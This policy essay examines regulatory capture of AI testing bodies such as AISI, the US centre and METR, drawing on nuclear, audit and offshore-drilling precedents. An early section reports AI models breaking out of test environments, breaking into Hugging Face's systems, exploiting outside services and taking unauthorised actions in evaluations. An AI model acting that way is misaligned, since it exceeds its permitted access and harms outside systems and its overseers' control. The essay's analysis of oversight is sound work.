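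Under the code, developers also write much of what the AI Office reads. Companies that sign must send the Office a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models and how they have dealt with those risks. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to use its enforcement powers to demand more, but it still has to suspect that something is missing from a company's report before it knows what to ask for.

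Despite those powers, other EU bodies still had to negotiate. The Next Web reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. An agency in this position can produce careful, independent findings about a model the developer has already replaced.

### Learning of accidents from the companies that had them

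AI models reached real systems during several cybersecurity tests in 2026. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, while the other models had internet access by mistake or, in AISI's test, by design. The public learned of most of the cases below from the company whose model was involved.

| Incident | Test | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | OpenAI's own evaluation | OpenAI, 21 July |
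| A Meta model exploited a weakness in an outside service | Testing by the security firm Irregular | Meta, 6 August |
| Claude models reached the open internet in four separate incidents | Evaluations built by one outside partner | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions | AISI's evaluation | AISI |

Companies voluntarily disclosed six of these seven incidents, counting Anthropic's four separately. They deserve some credit, because the disclosures were embarrassing and invited regulation. But we can't tell from these disclosures how many other incidents companies kept quiet about or missed.

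Anthropic did search for more incidents, by scanning a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is much better than waiting for an outsider to complain, but Anthropic designed the search and used its own model to look for that model's misbehaviour. A regulator could test the method with little effort by hiding a few invented incidents among the transcripts and checking whether the search found them.

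In its single exercise, AISI found unauthorised behaviour in ten of 122 runs. This rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and set some of them near-impossible tasks. Still, AISI's report gave the public an account of how Anthropic's model behaved that did not come from Anthropic. Without it, the public would have known about 2026's test failures mainly from companies that could choose what to publish and when.

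The US task force's order of 9 October, which requires developers to report security incidents, could reduce this dependence because officials would no longer have to rely on companies to volunteer bad news. They would still rely on companies to detect incidents and judge which ones are serious enough to report.

### Hearings and public comments

Legislators and rule-makers learn about AI from developers too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, where 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry, and argues that they told stories about AI's past and future that made some kinds of regulation seem natural and others infeasible or even anti-American.

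Like Kwak's account of borrowed views, the study concerns how officials come to see a subject as well as which facts they hear. But its description of the witnesses is rather broad. The senators also heard from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who warned of severe dangers, from news publishers in conflict with AI companies, and from former insiders who criticised their old employers. An analysis of what witnesses said also can't establish what the senators came to believe. A better way to study that would be to compare their questions or draft bills before and after the hearings.

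Written comments leave a better record. Anyone can comment when an American federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, and Wagner expected firms to flood agencies through this process. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such flooding in 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies. They collected 13,698 comments, removed short submissions, duplicates and unreadable files, and used a language model to extract the evidence cited in the remaining 2,664.

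Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in public comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They also found that a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of all self-citations.

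The result weakens the simplest version of Wagner's theory, in which firms overwhelm agencies with references, but it is weaker evidence that firms lack influence. A company with private data on its models may have nothing published to cite, and an official who cannot check the data may believe it anyway. The comparison also holds length constant, but a firm could overwhelm an agency with much longer comments. A company that cites little and still gets its way might be relying on its reputation, which would fit Kwak's theory better than Wagner's.

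Earlier research is mixed on whether comments change rules. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Yackee and others that found well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments they had rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, apparently to protect themselves in court. Counting how often an agency mentions a company would therefore exaggerate the company's influence.

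Comments also show only what firms were willing to put in writing publicly. The derivatives regulator's meetings with large firms became known because its chair counted them. If an AI company's engineers demonstrated a new model to officials in person, and the officials dropped a proposed test as a result, a study of public comments would find at most a short letter with few citations.

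## Career moves and personal ties between AI developers and their overseers

An official who watches a private demonstration may once have worked for the company giving it, or may hope to work there next. Either tie could affect how much she trusts the demonstration and would not appear in a public comment. Research on such ties in AI relies mainly on the impressions of people close to policymaking and on news reports.

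### What policy experts noticed

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and the researchers did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

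| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost America an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Managing information | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
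| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be near "the cool tech CEO" |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who oppose regulation |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 | Many industry comments on a federal risk framework |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 | Slowing the work of standards bodies |

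On status, one interviewee described executives who dismissed outside experts as "old" and presented the engineers who build AI as understanding it too well to fear it. Kwak gave a similar account of bank regulators and famous economists. Status probably affects AISI's technical staff less than legislators, since the staff can check many of an engineer's claims themselves.

Interviewees said that personal relationships mattered a good deal to professional lobbyists, and one thought an AI executive was influential partly because they were sociable and knew so many people. Interviewees thought group identity mattered less, and that it worked mostly through party loyalty or, in Europe, through appeals to support a home-grown company. No interviewee suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak believed financial regulators had with banks.

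This is weak evidence that cultural capture had not yet taken hold in AI. AISI was only a few months old at the time. Wei and colleagues list only two interviewees who had worked in government, a current and a former congressional staffer, and congressional staffers don't test models. Someone at a think tank could easily fail to notice that government testers had started calling a developer's staff "we".

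Wei and colleagues had little to suggest if such loyalty did develop. In the longer preprint of their study, they list possible remedies for many of the channels but none for group identity, where they call for more research. In the published version, they mention recruiting policymakers from varied backgrounds, changing agencies' cultures and warning officials about the problem. Many interviewees doubted that any targeted measure against cultural capture would work.

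The experts disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between an industry and the bodies that oversee it. Some didn't consider it a major problem in AI. Others expected it to become one once there were rules to interpret, because companies would compete to hire the people who wrote them. One expert compared AI with the young nuclear energy industry of the 1950s. This expert thought the revolving door especially likely in AI because most credible leaders on AI policy either have ties to the industry or would seek a job in it after leaving government. Another said that government ethics offices review conflicts of interest less rigorously in AI than in older industries, because they know too little about AI companies and the jobs people do there.

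### Counting cases in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They collected 25 of the articles themselves and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Two researchers labelled each article separately, then settled their differences. The team counted 249 instances of the mechanisms.

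The labels depended heavily on judgement. Before discussing them, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. Birhane and colleagues also define capture much more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. They include cases in which a company disregards privacy or copyright law, although a company can break a law without influencing the agency that enforces it.

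Ten of the articles described a revolving-door move: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of these cases, an official held a stake in a company while in office. Revolving-door moves appeared in 24% of the articles the researchers had collected themselves but only 5% of the Reuters sample. This gap gives some idea of how much people tend to overestimate the frequency of capture when they save striking stories about it.

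Even the 5% figure describes news coverage, not officials. Reuters will report that a former minister has joined an AI company, but probably not that a research engineer has left one for a government institute, even though the engineer will test the models. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether these mechanisms changed any regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency, but a count of news stories can't establish that.

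### From the companies to AISI

Developers were involved with AISI from the start. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Several of AISI's senior technical staff came from those companies. AISI says its chief technology officer, who also advises the prime minister on AI, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, who joined as research director and later became chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had also worked at OpenAI, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024). AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who have worked in industry, academic and non-profit laboratories.

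Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that one recent director of the UK AI Security Institute came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. His successor, appointed in August 2026, is a long-standing government adviser who had founded a consumer start-up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). A director who has never worked for a developer may find it easier to publish an unwelcome result, but still needs technical staff to explain what the result means.

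The role in an AISI job advert, *Sub Team Lead*, combines testing models with personal contact with their developers. It pays between £105,000 and £145,000 a year to help lead a "red team", which attacks models and their safeguards to find weaknesses. The same person would be a key point of contact for frontier developers and would work with teams at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. If one of these companies disputed a finding, the team leader might have to defend it while trying to keep the company cooperative.

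The American centre has hired staff from developers and also lost staff to them. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, joined Anthropic in 2025 after leaving government. Irving left AISI in 2026, but not for a developer. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a non-profit research organisation.

A job an official hopes to get may influence her more than one she has left. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, summarises conflicting research on this from other industries. Some studies found that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would reward officials for being good at their work. Others found that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more favourable to the industry in their final year in office.

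Both patterns could occur in the same AI tester. She might look hard for flaws in a company's safeguards because finding a clever way around them could impress a future employer, but she would have less reason to insist afterwards that the company delay a profitable release. Even a tester with a good record of finding flaws could therefore be influenced by the hope of a job.

### Ministers and advisers

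Anthropic has also hired people from the top of British politics. Sunak became an adviser to the company in 2025. In September 2026 it hired Matt Clifford, who had drafted the government's AI action plan and advised both Sunak and Keir Starmer. Clifford had left Downing Street a year earlier, according to a Guardian report relayed by AInauten.

The committee that then reviewed former ministers' new jobs advised Sunak not to lobby the British government for two years after leaving office. That period ended in July 2026. The committee had no power to punish anyone who ignored its advice.

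An opinion article in openDemocracy described Clifford as a lobbyist with the mobile number of every politician and official who matters. Those contacts, if he has them, don't show that he has changed any decision. Neither he nor Sunak tests models, so they are unlikely to affect how AISI words a finding. They could have more effect on ministers, who decide how much money AISI gets and whether to ask Parliament to give it legal powers.

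Cédric O, once France's minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned his lobbying for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. O had been known in government as a critic of the technology industry, so an official's record in office may be a poor guide to what he will argue for later. France also had its own reasons to protect a national company, so it is hard to say how much his contacts contributed.

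### A director removed within days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, apparently lost the leadership of the American centre because he had worked for a developer. The Commerce Department had chosen him as director. According to the headline carried by Ben's Bites' *Sources*, the Washington Post's sources said the White House had pushed him out after four days. MeriTalk, also citing the Post, reported that the White House did so once it realised he had worked for Anthropic.

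The official account gives no such reason. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still completing the paperwork to join when the Commerce Department chose someone else. A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

If the Post's sources are right, the White House was probably acting on a quarrel with one company rather than applying a general standard of independence. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but nothing in the reports suggests that anyone objected to that. A rule against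 recent employment at any developer would have treated the two jobs alike.

The change did not give the centre a more independent leader. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, and he left the centre after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official saying the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Fall took over just after the administration dropped Burns, which would give any director a reason to avoid displeasing the White House.

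### The dispute over METR

Private evaluators have faced similar complaints. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, September 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing safety groups were too close to the leading developers. Critics singled out people at METR, which had investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left for METR.

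Christiano's career shows how these ties can overlap. He worked at OpenAI and later led safety work at the US government's testing centre before joining the foundation's board.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. Taking no funding rules out the arrangement that corrupted the pollution audits in Gujarat, where plants paid their own auditors, but METR still depends on developers for access to their models. The timing of the appointment means that the investigator's spouse was not helping to govern the company's foundation during the investigation. A prospective appointment can also create a conflict, however, so it would help to know when OpenAI first approached him. The complaints Curi reports are about who the investigators are, and do not identify any finding that METR softened.

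Critics also objected to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money into AI safety. Many effective altruists think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so an evaluator who shared their views might be too harsh on a developer rather than too lenient. These links could still bias an evaluation, but it would be misleading to call that capture by the industry.

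A shared funder can connect officials to a developer more directly. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that a senior adviser in Joe Biden's White House recruited staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. The adviser and the recruits all had ties to a non-profit that received money from a major investor in Anthropic. Some people called this a conflict of interest, but the investor, the officials and the company may have arrived at the same policies independently because they had the same concerns about AI.

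METR's critics have interests of their own. The White House prefers developers to police themselves, and an executive might welcome an evaluator who asked easier questions. The alternatives Curi mentions would also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Elon Musk, who runs an AI developer, suggested that American and Chinese companies could review each other's models.

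A rival company acting as reviewer would at least want to find faults, like the challenger in Ben-Porath and colleagues' model. That challenger's presence removes the incentive to gamble on an impressive result. But companies that reviewed each other every few months could learn to trade leniency, much as the regulator and firm do in Martimort's model. Some people told Curi that the competition was too fierce for such reviews to happen.

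AI companies and safety officials defend evaluators' ties to developers by saying the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do. This defense serves their interests, but it is largely true. An evaluator that rejected every applicant with a former colleague, close friend or spouse at a developer would have few experienced candidates left.

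Recruiting from universities would be of limited help, because academics often need companies' money or computing power for research on large models. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled asking a small group of people at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and learning that a large share had.

### Competence and blind spots

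People who have worked at a developer know things that an outsider would take a long time to learn, such as which internal tests the company usually runs before a release. Von Knebel writes that the expertise needed to govern frontier AI is concentrated almost entirely in the companies that governments want to regulate.

This knowledge makes it harder for the company to hide a bad result. As in the scoring example based on Dye's approach, the more certain a regulator is that a developer ran a test, the worse she will assume the result was if the developer doesn't report it. A former employee's knowledge could make her more certain, at least until the company changed its methods.

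The same experience could also leave testers with the developer's blind spots. Suppose a developer's team and a government team each miss 20% of the dangerous faults in the developer's models. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of the faults will go undetected by both. If the government's testers trained at the same company and miss exactly the same faults, 20% will go undetected, and the teams' agreement will look like confirmation. Real teams would presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

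AISI's testers have found dozens of vulnerabilities that developers had missed, so they don't share all of the companies' blind spots. But both sides already knew to look for such weaknesses, and a shared blind spot is more likely to involve a danger that neither thought to test for. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained that the focus on generated text and images leads people to ignore other uses of AI, such as surveillance and policing.

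Testers may share such assumptions without being friendly to the industry. Irving wrote that he had never before worked anywhere "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". That attitude should make AISI's staff reluctant to excuse a dangerous model, but they may still agree with one another, and with safety researchers at the companies, about which dangers deserve attention.

Loyalty and blind spots also need different remedies. Assigning a former OpenAI researcher to test Anthropic's models would deal with any loyalty to her old employer, but she would still bring the same methods and assumptions. A colleague from GCHQ or a university might notice what she overlooks, even if he needed her to explain how the model worked.

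Testers might also resist a developer's influence by identifying strongly with their own profession, as Dutch financial supervisors seemed to do. But AI testing barely exists as a separate profession, and many government testers probably see themselves as AI researchers, like the people whose models they test.

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these ties change the results of AI tests. A government institute could start by having former employees of several developers grade the same test transcripts, along with colleagues who had never worked for a developer. If people from OpenAI graded OpenAI's models more gently than Anthropic's, and people from Anthropic did the reverse, the pattern could not be explained by some testers being stricter overall. With perhaps a handful of former employees from each company, an institute would detect only a large effect. It might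 also find the opposite, since people who left a company unhappy with its safety work may judge it more harshly than anyone else.

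## Safeguards tried in other sectors and their results

Over decades, regulators of older industries have responded to ties like these by moving inspectors between sites, restricting gifts and job changes, splitting agencies in two, testing products without the maker's help, and protecting staff who disagree. Many of these safeguards are common, but researchers have measured the effects of only a few.

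### Moving nuclear inspectors on

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors full-time at nuclear plants. These resident inspectors live nearby and deal with the same managers for years. Congress worried early on that they would lose their objectivity through so much contact, and the NRC responded partly by limiting how long an inspector could stay at one plant. It has since changed the limit five times. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) describes the limit's history up to the adoption of the seven-year limit.

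| From | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Moving was expensive and inspectors were leaving |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves would cost the agency experienced staff |
| 1988 | 5 years | To protect objectivity and bring in a fresh view |
| 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | To save money on moves |
| 2025 | 10 years | The agency had trouble filling the posts |

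In *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* (1983), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, argued against a fixed limit on how long an inspector could stay at one nuclear plant. Inspectors told GAO that they needed one to two years to get to know a plant. Some said that faults which had looked isolated at first later formed a pattern and led them to a deeper problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that a forced move would also cost an inspector about $7,700 on average. When the NRC first began ordering experienced inspectors to live at plants, 17% of its reactor inspectors left within a year, compared with 3.5% the year before.

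GAO preferred changing an inspector's supervisor every three years, having supervisors visit monthly, and occasionally sending inspectors to another plant for about two weeks. One inspector said that seeing other plants helped him judge whether his own was clean enough. The NRC still uses a version of this idea in its guidance for nuclear fuel facilities, which requires resident inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site (NRC, 2026).

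GAO's evidence that inspectors were objective was the weak part of its argument. The NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem, but GAO conceded that the agency had limited means of testing it. In its guidance, the NRC sensibly told supervisors to watch for inspectors who accepted a utility's account without checking it. But the NRC also considered it a good sign if an inspector supported management's final decisions and broadly agreed with regional managers about how serious an event was. An inspector who thought his managers were too soft on a utility could therefore have scored badly for objectivity.

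Callan told the commissioners in 1997 that the five-year limit appeared to have helped keep inspectors objective, but offered no measurements. His staffing figures suggest that the limit didn't affect many inspectors. If every inspector had stayed exactly five years and arrivals had been evenly spread, inspectors would have been at their plants for an average of 2.5 years so far. The actual average was 2.1 years for senior resident inspectors and 1.4 for the others. In the 1997 financial year, 39 of roughly 175 inspectors left the programme.

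The latest increase was also about staffing. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, supported a ten-year limit because moving every seven years made the job hard to fill, and did not discuss objectivity. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded that the Commission approved the change that September and ordered a later assessment of its effect on recruitment and retention. The Commission did not order an assessment of whether inspectors report less in their ninth year than in their third. The agency may also have been slow to update its rulebook, since a contents list that the NRC (2026) published in July still dated the chapter on objectivity March 2025.

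Even under the old limit, an exception added to NRC guidance in 2024 let senior managers give an inspector several consecutive tours at the same plant (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025). Two full tours would have lasted 14 years, and would last 20 under the new limit if the exception still applies. The inspector general had been investigating a complaint about an inspector who returned to a site to oversee a second plant run by the same company. He found no breach of policy, but said that the two sets of guidance were inconsistent.

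The limit on how long resident inspectors can stay at one nuclear plant has existed in some form for most of five decades, apparently without any published test of whether it works. The NRC could test it now, because teams from its regional offices also inspect these plants. It could check whether those teams find more faults missed by resident inspectors who have been at a plant for eight or nine years than by newer ones.

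### Rotating audit partners

Researchers know much more about rotation in accounting. An American public company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely, but the partner who leads the audit must step down after five years and stay off that company's audit for another five. Before Congress tightened the rules in 2002, the limits were seven years on and two years off. Rotation is supposed to stop partners from getting too close to a client's managers and bring in someone new to question old decisions.

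*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential records from the American audit regulator covering 3,333 companies and 3,852 changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. It compared each company with itself over time on measures such as accounting errors, fraud risk and faults found by the regulator. Audit quality did not decline as partners approached the end of their five-year terms, and there was little sign that a new partner improved it. However, companies announced corrections to past accounts more often in the two years after a handover, which might mean new partners were catching old mistakes.

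These results don't show that the limit is unnecessary. Every partner in the study worked under it, so the researchers could not observe the tenth year of a relationship. As they point out, five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline. American auditors also face lawsuits and outside inspections, and a second partner reviews their work. An AI tester who has dealt with one developer for five years may have none of these pressures to be careful.

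Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found in 2014 that rotating audit partners in China had a benefit. They had records, which outsiders rarely see, of the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Auditors required corrections more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The increase before the handover suggests that partners take more care when they know a colleague will soon read their files. If so, an agency could get some of the benefit without rotating staff by having a second official review each file.

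Other researchers have found harm from rotating audit partners. Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, reported lower financial reporting quality in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two, especially at larger clients. Gipper and colleagues list further studies that found improvement, decline or no change. They suggest that their stricter comparisons may explain why they didn't find the effects others had.

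The drawbacks of rotation are clearer than its benefits. Audit firms spend more hours on a client and earn lower fees in a new partner's first year, though they make up for both over the following years. For large, complicated clients, the new partner often shadows the old one before taking over. This probably protects quality, but it also gives the departing partner a chance to pass on her assumptions.

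Audit partners who are rotated off a client can also return to it later. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that a former partner was more likely to return if the client had faced larger corrections just before the partner's time away ended. Partners who returned treated their old clients more favourably, judging by how often they qualified their opinion of the accounts. An agency that rotates its staff should therefore also limit how soon they can go back to the same firm.

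Audit firms sometimes replace a partner before the limit requires it. When a partner left a client early without an obvious reason such as retirement or promotion, the client was more likely to have corrected its accounts the year before, and the regulator was more likely to have found serious faults in the audit. The firms were apparently removing some partners who did poor work. This resembles GAO's idea of moving individual inspectors when there is a reason to, but it depends on someone checking the work closely enough to notice problems.

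### Rules on gifts, meetings and jobs

Before 2010, a single agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased American waters to oil companies, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. Investigators from its parent department found that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and tickets to sports events from companies they oversaw. One inspector had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it, and had reported no violations.

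In August 2010 the agency's successor told staff in its district offices to report any conflict of interest and withdraw from the work it affected. Inspectors who came from industry could not inspect their former employer for two years. The rules probably caused the most difficulty in small coastal communities, where an inspector's relatives and friends might well work offshore. Nobody appears to have measured whether these rules changed what inspectors reported. The Munich gift experiment at least supports banning gifts instead of capping their value.

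The NRC similarly discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships (NRC, 2022). It also bars certain staff from owning shares in nuclear companies, but within about a year eleven employees reported owning banned shares. The inspector general found no sign, in the cases he had finished investigating, that these employees had worked on matters involving those companies.

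Rules about meetings are harder to enforce, because the people who break them may be the only ones who know. Managers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may hold private "drop-in" meetings with companies, but only for general conversation. If a meeting concerns a pending decision, the agency has to announce the meeting and publish a summary. In August 2019, managers used a drop-in meeting to discuss experiments on electrical explosions that can start fires at nuclear plants. The industry representatives asked the agency to stop the tests, and a manager stopped them the same day.

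The representatives had said that the test procedures were inadequate, and the manager agreed. But the agency later ran the experiments under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000. The inspector general concluded that the undocumented contacts had influenced a regulatory decision. If the managers had followed the rule, other experts could have assessed the objection before the tests stopped. An AI developer could make the same kind of request about a safety test, and its objection might be correct.

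Limiting contact can leave officials less well informed. ProMarket describes a model by Keith Schnakenberg and Ian Turner in which restricting influence to prevent capture has this effect. Publishing a record of each meeting avoids much of this problem because companies can still tell officials what they know, though they may say less if they expect competitors to read the record.

Under a US cooling-off rule, many senior federal employees may not contact their old agency on behalf of others for a year after they leave, but the ban applies only above a certain salary. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao examined federal pay records and found an unusual number of salaries just below that threshold. In agencies with broad powers and frequent contact with well-paying industries, about a third of regulators seemed to accept lower pay to avoid the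 ban. They also issued fewer and less costly rules.

This is good evidence that future jobs matter to regulators and that cooling-off rules reduce the value of those jobs. It is weaker evidence that the rules make regulators stricter, because the people most interested in industry jobs found a way around the ban. A ban that applied to every tester would be harder to avoid, but it could discourage skilled people from joining a government institute. That could be a serious loss in a young field such as AI, where most of the other jobs are at developers.

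### Separating promotion from oversight

An official can also be lenient because her own agency wants the industry to grow. From 1946 the US Atomic Energy Commission developed nuclear technology, and after 1954 it also promoted and licensed private nuclear power. Critics argued that it could not properly promote the industry and regulate it at the same time. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Its research and development work went to a new energy agency, and its regulatory work went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

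The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff and their habits. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced how the NRC worked. According to GAO, the number of NRC inspectors grew from about 200 in 1975 to about 475 by the end of 1982, so any later improvement in safety could have come from more inspectors, the lessons of the accident or the separation of regulation from promotion. The United States had no other nuclear regulator to compare the NRC with.

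The separation has also weakened over time. A 2024 law required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Supporters can reasonably say that needless delay also harms the public. Still, the law shows that legislators can bring a promotional aim back into an independent agency without merging it with another agency.

The Deepwater Horizon offshore drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The following month, the Interior Department decided to break up the Minerals Management Service. By October 2011 it had put royalties, leasing and safety inspections in three separate offices (Government Executive, 2012). The offices' work on permits, environmental reviews and inspections still overlapped, so the department had to write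 agreements on who would do what.

Five years later, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the new safety bureau had made limited progress in improving its investigations and still relied on policies and procedures from before the disaster. A GAO official was more positive in Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*. He said the bureau had made much progress in enforcing safety, but credited this more to employees in its regional offices than to its leaders, who had started several management projects and completed none.

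There is also some doubt about whether the old agency's structure was the main problem. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's volume, Christopher Carrigan questions whether capture explains the agency's behavior before the spill. Presidents and members of Congress had wanted more drilling and more revenue from it, and an agency that does what politicians want can look much like one that serves an industry. Splitting the agency would do little to change what those politicians wanted.

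In July 2026 the Trump administration merged leasing and safety again. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that Democrats and environmentalists thought this reversed key reforms made after the disaster. Senior lawmakers had already warned that it could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Within weeks the new Marine Minerals Administration proposed changes to the rules on exploratory drilling in the Arctic. In an announcement carried by Oil & Gas Online, *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*, the department said the changes would advance "American Energy Dominance" while keeping strong safety oversight.

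*Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported in late August that the agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was about to join the oilfield services company that had cemented the Deepwater Horizon's well. The move doesn't show that he favoured Halliburton while in office, but it shows that officials can still move to the industry they regulated after their agency is reorganised.

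Separation probably helps most when an agency would otherwise have to choose between conflicting goals of its own, as the Japanese nuclear regulator did when it was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power. The American AI testing centre is in a similar position because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business. Moving it out of the department would remove that conflict, but its testers would still know the same engineers and rely on the same companies for access.

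### Tests the company does not control

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to hundreds of thousands of women. European law let manufacturers choose and pay a private body to certify their devices, and PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. Its auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and employees hid the industrial silicone before each visit. The auditors did not examine the company's business records or have the implants tested. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

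In 2013 the European Commission recommended that certifiers of medical devices make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every three years. A 2017 regulation made the visits compulsory but lowered the minimum to one every five years. Certifiers must also test samples of the product or check how the company makes it. Manufacturers pay for the visits, and an auditor may find that the people she needs are away. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether the visits catch more faults.

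The best evidence on surprise visits comes from hospitals. Lars Ehlers and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced accreditation visits and found that the unannounced visits detected no more problems. A few weeks' notice may not help a hospital much if its faults lie in staff habits or missing records. The breast implant maker PIP, however, could hide its use of unapproved silicone by moving some barrels before an inspection. Surprise therefore seems most useful when a company can hide the problem quickly, as an AI developer could by switching on a safeguard before officials arrive.

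A surprise visit to the laboratory would not have exposed Volkswagen's diesel fraud, because the cars' software detected when they were being tested. It turned the pollution controls up under the conditions of the official emissions test, such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and down again on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy in 2013, while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

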